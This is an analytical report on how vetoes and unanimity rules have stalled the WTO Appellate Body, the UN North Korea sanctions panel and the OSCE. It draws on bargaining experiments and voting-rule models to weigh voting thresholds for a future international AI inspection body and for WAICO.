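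Some governments think the United States is breaking the WTO's dispute rules by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. The rules say that "vacancies shall be filled as they arise", which these governments read as a duty on every member. But the rules also require consensus for appointments, and they don't specify what happens if a member keeps objecting. A panel could rule on the question, but the United States could then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

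It is hard to tell whether the United States is a hold-out or an opponent. It linked its refusals to the need for reform, and its list of complaints looks like a list of demands. But in the 2020 report it expressly declined to dictate solutions, so the other members had to guess what would satisfy it. In the USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the United States recalled years of reform talks and suggested that members first consider whether a reformed system was possible at all. It now looks more like an opponent, at least of an appeals body resembling the old one.

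### Appeals into the void

A panel's ruling takes effect only if neither side appeals. Since December 2019, a losing government has been able to block a ruling by appealing to a body that has no members. Trade diplomats call this an appeal "into the void".

The WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). (The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) gives the same number for disputes with appeals pending at the end of 2022. It probably includes appeals that governments filed before the Appellate Body lost its quorum.)

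The United States has used this escape itself. In February 2026 a panel had ruled on American tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed that ruling at the same meeting where it blocked the appointments for the 95th time. Its veto has in effect given every WTO member, including the 132 that want the Appellate Body back, a way to opt out of rulings they dislike.

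People at the WTO disagree about how much this matters. Its director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says the "most frustrating myth" is that the system has stopped functioning, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Governments filed more complaints in 2025 than in any year since 2019, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026), a trade law blog post. Over two years, members let five panel reports take effect without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves, as reported in *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a March 2026 WTO release on EIN Presswire.

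The trade lawyer Lester found in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that losing governments had appealed most panel reports to the non-functioning Appellate Body, which made WTO obligations extremely difficult to enforce. The EU also complains in *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, 2026) that members no longer have guaranteed access to binding rulings with a right of appeal.

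The figures on new complaints show that governments still find the process useful, but they are weak evidence of whether the losers comply. Settlements are also ambiguous, because a government that knows its opponent can keep a ruling from taking effect will probably accept a worse deal, and the dispute will still count as settled.

The blockage has also weakened a remaining check, the trade rule that lets a member block only the first request for a panel. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected when Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which the blockage has left unable to hear cases.

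### The interim appeal arrangement

In April 2020 the EU and 18 other WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise not to block rulings in disputes with each other by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. They send appeals to three arbitrators from a pool of ten instead. An existing WTO rule lets two governments agree to arbitration, so the arrangement did not need American consent.

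The MPIA grew to 62 members when Cambodia joined in September 2026, and it covers 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Its members include China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom. They still have to renew the pool of arbitrators periodically, as they did in 2025, but the United States has no say in that.

By March 2026 the MPIA had resolved only two appeals. Okonjo-Iweala argues that this count is the wrong measure, because members have also promised not to block each other's rulings. That seems fair, since such a promise works best when nobody has to invoke it, though this also makes the arrangement's effect hard to measure.

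The MPIA's main weakness is that the United States, which caused the problem, does not belong to it. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that a party can still appeal into the void whenever either side of a dispute is outside the arrangement. The MPIA therefore won't help Brazil, which is a member, with the new duties. Lester calls it a partial solution for the same reason.

A reform could still remove the gap left by the disabled appeals body. In October 2026 WTO members discussed making panel reports final, which would abolish appeals. But the General Council met that month without reaching any decision on reform, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

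### The North Korea sanctions panel

For 15 years, the UN's panel of experts on North Korea monitored how governments carried out the Security Council's sanctions on the country's nuclear and missile programmes. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal and China abstained, according to the Croatian news report *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan* (tportal). The panel disbanded in April.

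China's abstention did not affect the outcome, because a yes vote from China could not have overcome Russia's veto. Abstaining let China avoid choosing between defending the panel and helping to end it. The vote does not show whether China wanted the panel gone.

China and Russia both had something to lose from close monitoring. The Security Council has made it unlawful for UN members to let North Koreans earn income on their territory. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* of September 2026, eleven governments estimated that 20,000 to 70,000 North Korean labourers were in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, some of them building military drones. These estimates describe the situation after the veto, and the governments that made them are hardly neutral. Still, the panel was clearly monitoring the conduct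 of a state that could end its work.

The sanctions on North Korea survived because any permanent member could veto a resolution to lift them, as with the 1990 sanctions on Iraq. A veto could end the panel, however, because its mandate needed regular renewal. Governments are still legally required to enforce the sanctions, but no UN panel of experts reports on whether they do.

### The eleven-state monitoring team

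In October 2024, about six months after the panel disbanded, eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Russia can't veto the team's work because the team doesn't need the Security Council's approval.

The team has continued to publish information on sanctions violations. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 labourers abroad, who earned it $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Before publishing, the team notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond. Governments can also act on such findings without the UN. In October 2026, eleven countries and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over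 North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

The team relies on participating governments and public information, and it acknowledges that it cannot independently verify all media reports. The upper end of its estimate for workers is nearly three times the lower end. A UN panel might not have done much better, since it would also have depended on cooperation from China and Russia.

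The team's other weakness is its standing. Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, reports that North Korea dismissed the team as a "ghost group" and its scrutiny as unlawful interference. North Korea would probably have rejected a UN report as well, but China and Russia can more easily ignore eleven foreign governments than a panel they helped create and whose mandate they had renewed year after year. The eleven seem to recognise this, because they still want the Security Council to restore the old panel with the same strength and structure.

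### Budgets at the OSCE

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) observes elections and runs field missions. Its 57 participating states, including Russia and the United States, adopt its budget by consensus. After 2021, it had no approved budget until 19 March 2026.

Several states used their vetoes during those years. The journalist Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* that Russia objected mainly to the work of the OSCE's human rights office, while Armenia and Azerbaijan objected to its activities related to their conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. The United States later demanded cuts of more than 10% and signalled that it might leave.

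The OSCE kept operating because its members released money month by month at the 2021 level. That money bought less as prices rose. At 5% annual inflation, for example, a frozen budget loses about 18% of its purchasing power in four years. Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026) describes strain on the OSCE's field missions and long-term planning.

A budget rollover helps an organ survive, but it also favors members that want it to shrink. Russia's ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said in November 2026 that without a deal the previous year's funding would continue, so the OSCE would not run out of money, according to Sputnik's *Russia, US Oppose Increasing OSCE’s Budget* (2026). A state that is content with a frozen budget can wait a long time. It can also withhold its dues, which doesn't require a vote. Russia owed the OSCE almost €22 million at the end of 2025, according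 to Ukraine's mission in Vienna.

Unlike the United States at the WTO, the OSCE's objectors asked for things other members could deliver. The 2026 budget was €123.1 million, 10.9% below the 2021 level, which met the American demand. More than 100 of about 2,000 staff had to leave, according to the OSCE (2026). In November 2026 the members agreed on a budget for 2027. TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026) reports that Russia joined the consensus after the drafters took its comments into account, and that spending on the humanitarian institutions Russia dislikes will stay at the 2026 level.

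The chairmanship is more dangerous because it isn't extended automatically. OSCE states choose a different country to chair the organisation each year, also by consensus, and on 4 December 2026 a ministerial meeting in Lugano ended without agreement on a chair for 2027, although six countries had applied. Infobae's *El consejo ministerial de la OSCE se cierra sin acuerdo* (2026) reports that Russia routinely blocks NATO members, Turkey rejects Cyprus and the EU rejects Georgia. A senior Swiss official warned that without a chair the OSCE's permanent council would not meet and the organisation could take no decisions.

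A complete halt is not certain, since the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, spoke of a "transitional operating mode" instead (Report, *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says*, 2026). But the OSCE's 57 states, which survived more than four years without a budget under the same consensus rule, may be in serious trouble after a few weeks without a chair.

### How long each organ lasted

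None of these organs inspects sites with its members' approval. The closest match for the decision to approve an inspection is Brazil's request for a trade panel, where the United States objected to an inquiry into its own conduct. Several draft AI treaties contain the same decision points.

| Recurring decision | Case | What happened once a member withheld consent |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of judges or inspectors | United States and the WTO's Appellate Body | It stopped taking new appeals after about two and a half years, counted from the first expired term in June 2017 |
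| Choice of a chair | Several states at the OSCE | Unresolved on 4 December 2026, with the Swiss chairmanship ending that month |
| Budget | Russia, Armenia, Azerbaijan and the United States at the OSCE | It kept working for more than four years on frozen funds |
| Renewal of the mandate | Russia and the UN's North Korea panel | It disbanded about a month after the veto |
| Approval of an inspection | Nearest case: the American objection to Brazil's trade panel | The inquiry has to wait until Brazil asks again |
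| Adoption of a report | WTO members that appeal into the void | Panels still work, but a loser can stop a ruling from taking effect |

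## What a unanimity requirement costs and what it protects

The WTO's Appellate Body, the North Korea panel and the OSCE all ran into trouble because a member withheld its consent. But people study those cases because something went wrong, so the cases are a poor guide to how much harm a veto does on average. They also leave out a possible benefit, since some members might never have joined without a veto.

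Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, describe a framework from a 1962 book by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock for comparing what unanimity costs with what it protects. Every voting rule has decision costs, such as the time members spend haggling, and external costs, which are the losses a member suffers when others outvote it. When more members have to agree, decision costs rise and external costs fall. A unanimity rule protects each member from being outvoted but also gives each one a reason to hold out.

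### Where governments keep a veto

Of 266 intergovernmental organisations that began between 1944 and 2005, 35% started with unanimity or consensus in their main decision-making body. Another 44% chose majority voting and 18% chose weighted voting, which gives some members more votes than others. The rest set no rule at first.

Whether an organisation chooses unanimity depends a lot on how many founders it has and what it deals with. In a statistical model of these founding rules, an organisation with five founders has about a 50% chance of choosing unanimity. With 15 founders the chance is about 25%, and above 40 it is close to zero. Dealing with international security raises the chance by 48 percentage points. Development banks mostly choose weighted voting, presumably because they need the states that provide most of the money.

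An AI inspectorate would combine features of these types that favour different voting rules. Its security role would favour a veto, and its dependence on a few leading developers would favour either a veto or extra votes for them. If it admitted every UN member, though, its size would favour majority voting.

The figures cover about 80% of the organisations from that period and record only the initial rule for ordinary business. They also count consensus as unanimity, which hides the widespread and abrupt increase in consensus that Gould (2016) found in the rules of 219 organisations. Gould's *Decision-Making in International Organizations* argues that this was a move towards greater opacity. That fits the EU's experience with Ukraine's membership bid, where several governments kept quiet about their doubts while Hungary objected for them.

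### Do organisations decide more without one?

Political scientists call giving up the national veto "pooling". *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes it from delegation, in which states hand tasks to international officials or judges. A government can do one without the other. WTO members, for instance, delegated the power to rule on appeals but kept a veto over appointments.

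The broadest evidence on pooling and output covers 30 organisations, half global and half regional, from 1980 to 2011. The analysis compares each organisation's output in a given year with its own average in all earlier years. It doesn't compare raw counts across organisations because the EU adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen.

Organisations that pooled more authority did somewhat better on this index. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the sample in majority voting is associated with a rise of 0.14. For comparison, the EU's index rose by 0.04 from 2010 to 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty expanded majority voting in 2009, and that rise meant about 120 more decisions.

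The effect is real but fragile. It appears in the long run but not, on average, in the short run. In organisations that had relied on consensus, adding some majority voting was associated with a short-term fall in output. The separate effect of pooling also disappears once the model allows it to vary with how much members delegate.

Counting decisions is a crude way to test a voting rule's effect, because a body can adopt 120 minor resolutions while the one that matters stays blocked. Governments that already get along are also probably more willing to give up their vetoes, so their good relations may explain both the voting rule and the number of decisions.

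### Students dividing money

A laboratory experiment avoids that last problem because the experimenter picks the rule. Miller and Vanberg put 48 Oxford students into groups of three and gave each group £20 to divide. Every member wrote a proposal, all three voted on each one, and a random draw decided which vote counted. A proposal needed two votes to pass in half of the sessions and all three in the other half. The money shrank by 10% after each failed round. The students did this 15 times with changing partners, and one of the 15 determined their pay.

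First-round proposals passed 87% of the time under majority rule and 70% of the time under unanimity. Part of the gap is expected because a proposer under unanimity needs two other people to agree instead of one. If each of them independently accepted 87% of the time, both would accept about 76% of the time.

The rest seems to come from people bargaining harder. According to the theory, a member could expect to get about 30% by waiting. Students rejected 64% of offers of around that size under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. The voting rule made no difference for better offers.

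Holding out gained objectors only a little money. In 22 cases, a student voted against a proposal under the unanimity rule and the group had to try again. On average, the objector was offered 28% of the money in the rejected proposal and 32% in the next one. Because the pot had shrunk from £20 to £18, the objector's offer rose only from £5.60 to £5.76, while the group as a whole lost £2.

In the last ten periods, more than three quarters of the proposals made by students under majority rule gave one member nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave everyone at least 30%.

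So the additional first-round failures under unanimity cost a group about 34p on average, or 11p each. Being excluded under majority rule cost a student more than £6. A student who cared only about average earnings should prefer majority rule, because whatever the excluded member loses goes to the other two. A student who worried about ending up with nothing would probably pay the 11p for unanimity.

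The sample is small, and the difference in passage rates is only just significant (p = 0.04). Miller and Vanberg note that their test treats the votes as independent, which may overstate the result's significance. Their follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), supports the result, again finding more delay under unanimity in both small and large groups. They had expected the gap to widen in larger groups, but it didn't. This seems at odds with Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem, under which the chance of unanimous agreement approaches zero as numbers grow. But the theorem is about people who hide what a deal is worth to them, whereas the students all knew how much money they were dividing.

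Talking doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion raised the risk that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, but groups under a unanimity rule still talked longer.

### One veto instead of three

In an AI governance body, every member may have a formal veto, but only a few leading developers can make an agreement fail by refusing it. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) comes closer to that situation, because its groups of three decided by majority vote but one member had a veto.

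In experiments, committees with a veto player took longer and reached less consensus than committees without one. The veto was especially valuable to a member who was also making the proposal. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had one. *Dissertation abstract* (2007), which summarises the same kind of experiment, reports that a failed vote destroyed 50% of the money in "urgent" committees and 5% in the others. It suggests that a committee could curb a veto player by limiting that player's right to make proposals, for instance by barring it from the chair.

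Sung (2012), in *Delays in multilateral trade negotiations*, applies this to the WTO's Doha Round, arguing that the United States, the European Community, Brazil and India may have caused delays because they were strong enough to block agreement. That is a large extrapolation from a three-player game, because the Doha talks covered many subjects at once and each of those four had to answer to voters and industries at home.

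*Veto power and coalition formation in the commons* is closer to the hold-out problem. Five players shared a resource, and how heavily they used it depended on which coalitions they formed. In one version, a randomly chosen player set the size of a coalition and the selected members had to join. In the other, the selected members could refuse and make a counter-proposal. All five ended up in one coalition more often when nobody could refuse. Only the second version resembles diplomacy, since governments can always refuse to join a treaty, but comparing the two isolates the effect of the right to refuse on cooperation.

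### What students can tell us about states

The 17-point gap between the two rules at Oxford is no basis for estimating how many months a unanimity rule would add to negotiations over an AI treaty. Students in a laboratory earn a few pounds, usually with strangers they won't meet again, and have no parliament, army or long-distrusted rival to consider.

Miller and Vanberg's game also had a lowest possible share of zero, so nobody could lose by agreeing. Any student who blocked a deal was after a better one, and was therefore a hold-out rather than an opponent in the terms used earlier. If the leading AI states prefer no agreement to any they could get, we can learn little about them from these experiments.

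The experiments do show that a unanimity rule can cause delay by itself, even among people who have nothing against each other and would all gain from a quick deal. Governments are probably prone to the same delay, since they have more to gain from holding out and more time to do it.

### When waiting is worth it

Delay can leave a group better off. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023) gave groups of three $24 to divide and told them the pot might grow if they waited. Each time a group failed to agree, there was a 20% chance that the game would end. Otherwise, the next pot was equally likely to be $24 or $48. A group that held out for $48 could expect about $32 on average, more than the $24 it could divide immediately.

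Groups put off dividing the small pot 80% of the time under unanimity and 54% of the time under majority rule. Under majority rule, members accept a decent offer because they fear being left out in the next round and getting nothing, whereas unanimity lets them wait without that risk. Voters rejected 58% of the proposals to divide the small pot under unanimity, against 7% under majority rule. In nearly half of the rejections under unanimity, a single vote was enough to block the proposal, and here that vote helped the group.

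Whether AI negotiations look like this depends on what the negotiators are waiting for. If a way of checking data centres without exposing model weights is two years off, a deal then might be worth far more than one today, and a state that blocks a clumsy early version could be right. But Agranov and colleagues' groups risked only the pot by waiting, while governments that wait for better verification also have to live with unverified AI development in the meantime.

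### Getting states to join

The most practical argument for a veto is that some states won't join without one. When bauxite producers founded an association in the 1970s, Australia was the only developed country among them and expected the others to outvote it, so it wanted unanimity. The others agreed because the association would have been little use without one of the biggest producers.

More systematic evidence supports the same conclusion. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that founding treaties are more likely to contain vetoes or exit clauses when the founders are very unequal in power. The two work as substitutes, since a state that can leave an organisation has less need to block its decisions.

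Giving members an easy exit in place of a veto would be attractive for an AI body if it worked. This seems fine for measures that are worth having without the leading developer. But if a measure depends on that developer, its threat to leave is as good as a veto, and the other members have gained nothing.

Members may not need a very strong veto to feel safe, however. *Why do People Veto?* (2000) tested three degrees of veto power in a bargaining game. The people making offers were afraid of a stronger veto, but the people who held it cared only about having one at all. If governments are anything like that, a limited veto might be enough to bring them in. (Governments have lawyers who read the small print, so perhaps they aren't.)

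In practice, a veto protects strong states at least as much as small ones. *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) analyses a game in which talks can break down, leaving some members better off than others. Under unanimity, the better a member would do without a deal, the more it gets in the deal. Under weaker rules, doing well without a deal can hurt a member, because the others may leave it out in favour of one that will accept less. A leading AI developer that would do well without an agreement therefore has good reason to insist on unanimity.

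### Protection from the majority

The students who ended up with nothing best illustrate what a veto prevents. A majority can leave others with nothing without ill will, once it notices that it doesn't need their votes.

In a council on AI, a majority could burden a minority through rules that look neutral. Suppose two of ten member states make all the advanced chips. The other eight could vote for a rule that every chip maker must reserve a fifth of its output for members at cost price. The rule would apply to all ten equally but cost the eight nothing. Even a four-fifths voting threshold would not protect the two producers, because the other eight could meet it.

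Unanimity lets two members with small losses block a measure that brings large gains to the other eight. Defenders of unanimity have long replied that the eight could compensate the two. Miller and Vanberg take this side, and logically they are right, because if the total gain is positive, some set of payments leaves everyone better off. But members have to find those payments while each exaggerates its losses, which creates the decision costs.

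Buchanan and Tullock thought that majority voting was acceptable where a constitution limits what the majority may decide, and that the case for unanimity grows as those limits weaken. A treaty could set such limits by listing what inspectors may see and letting members vote only on items in that list.

### Getting states to comply

A state that loses a vote can still refuse to obey. In a 2006 model, the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli ask which voting rules survive when no outside authority can make a state comply.

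Suppose the council of ten votes on one measure a year. Each state has an 80% chance of gaining 2 from the measure and a 20% chance of losing 5, and the measure works only if all ten carry it out. With eight supporters, the gains total 16 and the losses 10, so the measure is worth adopting. With seven, the losses of 15 exceed the gains of 14. The ideal rule therefore requires eight votes out of ten.

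A state that has just lost such a vote can either accept the loss of 5 or refuse, after which cooperation ends for good. It will comply only if the future decisions are worth at least 5 to it.

| Votes needed | Average yearly value to each state | Value of the future, discounted at 10% a year | Discounted at 20% | Loss a state may have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
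| 8 | 0.74 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 1.1 | None |

At a 10% discount rate, the outvoted state complies and the council can use the eight-vote rule. At 20%, it refuses, so the eight-vote rule fails and only unanimity is left. Unanimity produces decisions in only about one year in nine, but no state ever has to accept a loss.

Raising the threshold from eight to nine does not help. The outvoted state still loses 5, and it can expect less benefit from future votes because the council adopts fewer good measures. The surprising part of Maggi and Morelli's result is that if states won't comply with the best majority rule, they won't comply with any threshold between it and unanimity either.

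Two things weaken the argument. First, the example assumes that the measure fails if anyone defects. With inspections, a member that refuses to be inspected may still get most of the benefit, in which case even a unanimous decision needs enforcement. Second, compliance under unanimity can look better than it is, because states can easily obey rules that require very little of them.

Preferences can also change after the vote. A state that agreed to a rule five years ago may now find it intolerable, but under unanimity any member satisfied with the rule can refuse to revise it. The state was willing to comply at first because it had a veto, but other members' vetoes now give it a reason to stop.

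### A majority with a veto

Unanimity gives members one way to say no, whether they have a mild doubt or a vital interest at stake. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compares it with a rule under which a proposal passes if a majority votes for it and nobody uses a veto. Under that rule, a member can vote against a proposal without vetoing it.

Requiring fewer votes than unanimity can make better use of what members collectively know. Suppose an inspection method is either sound or flawed, and experts in each of ten states independently judge it correctly 70% of the time. If every state votes as its experts advise, a sound method wins all ten votes less than 3% of the time. If six votes are enough, a sound method passes 85% of the time and a flawed one about 5% of the time.

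Under unanimity, states would tend to vote yes despite their experts' doubts, for the same reason as the jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. With a separate veto, they can vote honestly, and a state that the method would seriously harm is as well protected as it is under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues conclude that majority rule with a veto does better than unanimity, in theory and in their experiments.

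CARICOM members can abstain to express mild opposition. Consensus is worse in this respect because unspoken doubts don't count at all.

A unanimity requirement does little about holdouts. It relies on members saving the veto for measures that would really hurt them. A state that wants a concession will use the veto whenever that helps it get one, and the other members won't be able to tell whether its objection is sincere. The requirement works well for states that are unsure how a body's decisions will affect them, and AI bodies have many of these, but the states that cause the most concern don't have this uncertainty.

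### Rules with a short life

Whether a veto is worth having depends heavily on how long the rule will last. Suppose a measure is worth 3 a year to each state, and unanimity would delay it by one year, so each state would lose 3. Majority rule avoids the delay, but each state runs a one-in-ten risk that the others add a clause that harms it by 10 a year for as long as the measure applies. The expected harm is 1 a year.

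With these numbers, a state should want the veto if the measure will last more than three years and prefer majority rule if it will last less. Over ten years, the state loses 10 from the risk and only 3 from the delay. If the measure will be obsolete in eighteen months, the loss from the risk falls to 1.5, while the loss from the delay is still 3.

Technical rules on frontier AI look short-lived. For example, if the right threshold for deciding which data centres to inspect changes every six months and members need a year to agree on each update, the threshold will be two revisions out of date when they adopt it. A bad threshold adopted by majority vote would do limited damage before the next one replaced it.

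Anesi and Bowen, in *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, reach a similar conclusion about trying out new policies. Their committee chooses each period between a risky reform and a safe alternative. It can experiment as much as it should if members can make even small transfers to each other, unless some members have a veto, in which case there must be enough redistribution to win them over. AI bodies have no budget for paying reluctant governments, so a veto is likely to leave the existing rules in place. Those rules correspond to the model's safe alternative, but they may not be safe in practice.

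The calculation changes when the harm outlasts the rule. If inspectors copy a company's model weights and somebody leaks them, repealing the rule won't undo the leak. In the example above, a one-in-ten risk of a single loss of 40 is an expected loss of 4 for a state, which is more than it loses from the year's delay, however soon the rule expires. A veto over what inspectors may copy is therefore much easier to defend than a veto over the threshold.

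Fast change can make states more or less likely to comply. In the example based on Maggi and Morelli's model, an impatient state with a 20% discount rate defied the majority because the future was worth only 3.7 to it. If the council took two such decisions a year instead of one, the state would have more chances to win later votes, so the future would be worth roughly twice as much and the state would comply. But a state that expects to be so far ahead in two years that it won't need the council will count only those two years. The council would then have to take about five such decisions a year, instead of two, to make complying worthwhile.

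A sensible treaty might therefore let a majority update technical details but keep the veto for access to secrets. The leading developers would have to believe that the majority won't use technical updates to get around the veto. They will be aware of the risk, since a threshold can be set low enough to open every laboratory in the country.

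## Changing how many members must agree

If nine states in the council of ten want inspections and H objects, the obvious remedy is to require fewer than ten votes. How much this weakens H depends on how many allies it then needs to block inspections. If a proposal needs k votes out of n, it fails when at most k − 1 members vote for it, so the blocking minority is n − k + 1 members.

| Votes needed out of ten | Members needed to block |
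|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 |

(This counts an abstention as a refusal. Where only the votes cast count, n is the number of members that vote.)

A lower threshold also makes objectors compete with each other. Suppose six states support inspections and the other four would lose 1, 2, 3 and 4. Under unanimity, the supporters have to compensate all four, at least 10 in total, and each of the four can exaggerate its loss. If seven votes are enough, the supporters need only one of the four. They can start with the state that would lose 1, and if it asks for much more than 2, they can make a deal with the state that would lose 2 instead. The four could agree to refuse together, but each would be tempted to accept a separate deal.

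But the three remaining states then lose a total of 9 without compensation, which unanimity would have prevented.

### Weighted votes

Suppose one power in the council holds 30% of the votes and the other nine states share the remaining 70% equally.

| Share of votes needed | How the large power can block | How many of the others can block without it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | With two allies | 6 |
| Two thirds | With one ally | 5 |
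| 70% | With one ally | 4 |
| 75% | Alone | 4 |
| 85% | Alone | 2 |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses the threshold in the last row for amendments and for changes to members' quotas, which determine their votes. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note, only the United States has enough votes to block these decisions alone.

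Weighted voting would prevent most hold-outs in an AI body, but not the ones that matter most. If the United States and China each held 30% of the votes, a 75% threshold would give a veto to each of them and to no other state. That might persuade them to join. Forethought tentatively links the United States' absence from the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, to its lack of weighted voting. But weighted voting doesn't always replace vetoes. ITER, the international fusion project, gives the EU about 45% of the votes but requires unanimity for setting its budget, choosing its director-general and admitting new members.

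Intelsat, which ran an early international satellite network, lowered its voting threshold when a decision was delayed. Under its interim rules, important decisions initially needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. After 60 days the extra requirement dropped to 8.5%, which the United States could find without European support. The Europeans could therefore hold up a decision for only 60 days. An AI council could require nine votes at first and seven after two months, which would give a worried member time to make its case.

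### WAICO's fallback vote

WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation, is the main AI body with a fallback vote. Magliveras describes the rule, which is in Article 7 of WAICO's founding agreement. The Council, which makes WAICO's decisions, first seeks consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. At least two thirds of all members must attend.

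With the 29 original signatories as members, the quorum is 20. If all 20 vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, because 13 would be only 65%. (Magliveras gives the number as 13, which is right if one of the 20 abstains.) If five of the 20 abstain, ten votes are enough, and if eight abstain, eight of the 29 states can decide for the whole organisation.

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 signatories, according to the business outlet Yicai (2026). If all 38 became members, the quorum would be 26. A proposal would need 18 votes if only a quorum attended, or 26 if every member attended and voted.

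Thirteen states could then block a proposal at a full meeting by voting no. They could also block it by staying away, which would leave 25 members present, one short of the quorum, and put no votes against the proposal on record. If exactly 26 members attended, one state might be able to stop the vote by walking out, depending on whether the rules of procedure require a quorum at the moment of voting.

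The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Later that month, Russia's government accepted it and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported. The Russian business site Klerk (2026) gives 26 November as the date both the Russian decree and the agreement itself took effect. The agreement's date may be a mistake, since only China and Russia seem to have completed their procedures.

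If WAICO starts with three members, two of them make a quorum. Magliveras warns that one vote in favour could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member present abstains, because one vote out of two is only half. If all three vote, any two can outvote the third.

The early members may have a lasting advantage because they can write the rules of procedure, which could settle who decides that the Council has exhausted every effort to reach consensus. If the chair or a majority can decide this, the threat of a vote is credible. If the decision itself requires consensus, a holdout can block the vote.

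We will learn little from WAICO's rule about how to deal with a reluctant leading developer, even once the Council has used it. The 37 signatories listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* include neither the United States nor any EU state, and SESEC notes that most of the members have limited technological capabilities. China is the only leading AI power that the Council could outvote, but it started the project and hosts the headquarters, so it's hard to imagine 26 members trying. Any member that lost an important vote could also leave with a year's notice.

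### What an unused vote does

A fallback vote can change a decision even if nobody calls for it. Suppose the ten states would accept at most 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 days of inspections a year, respectively. Under consensus alone, they can agree on at most 5 days. If seven votes are enough once consensus fails, 30 days can pass, since seven states would accept that many.

If the most reluctant state refuses an offer, the inspectors now get 30 days instead of none. So if the others offer 25 for the sake of a united front, it should accept. No state objects when the chair asks, so the record still shows a consensus, but the inspectors get five times as many days as before.

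This helps explain why EU ministers were unanimous in more than half of their public votes last year, even on matters where a majority could have decided. Forethought also notes that formal votes are rare at the World Bank and on the IMF's executive board. Members know the voting weights and can work out the result beforehand, so a member that would lose has little reason to insist on a formal vote.

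Votes are also rare at the WTO, but the effect on bargaining is different. Under the WTO's *Article IX Decision-Making*, a majority of the votes cast decides when members can't reach consensus, unless other provisions require something else. With 166 members, 84 votes would always be a majority. Members have hardly ever used this power, and a government that blocks a decision doesn't expect them to start. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that the rules of the WTO's predecessor, the GATT of 1947, mentioned voting but not consensus. Members gradually came to decide by consensus anyway, and the WTO's drafters wrote that practice into its rules and kept voting as a fallback.

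The plainest reason members leave the useful power to call a vote unused is that winning a vote doesn't make the loser comply. If H is a leading developer, the other nine states could easily outvote it, but if H then defied the decision or left, they would have been better off not voting. H knows this, so the threat of a vote won't change its position.

Members also worry about their own future defeats. A state that wins by 84 votes to 82 on fisheries may be among the 82 on farm subsidies. The big trading powers have the most to fear, because if each state has one vote, 84 small economies could outvote all of them. A government might therefore let others block a decision it wanted in order to keep the habit of consensus.

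A fallback vote is most useful against a member that the others can do without, or one that would object but still comply. That probably describes most of the UN's 193 members, but perhaps not the two or three that matter most to frontier AI.

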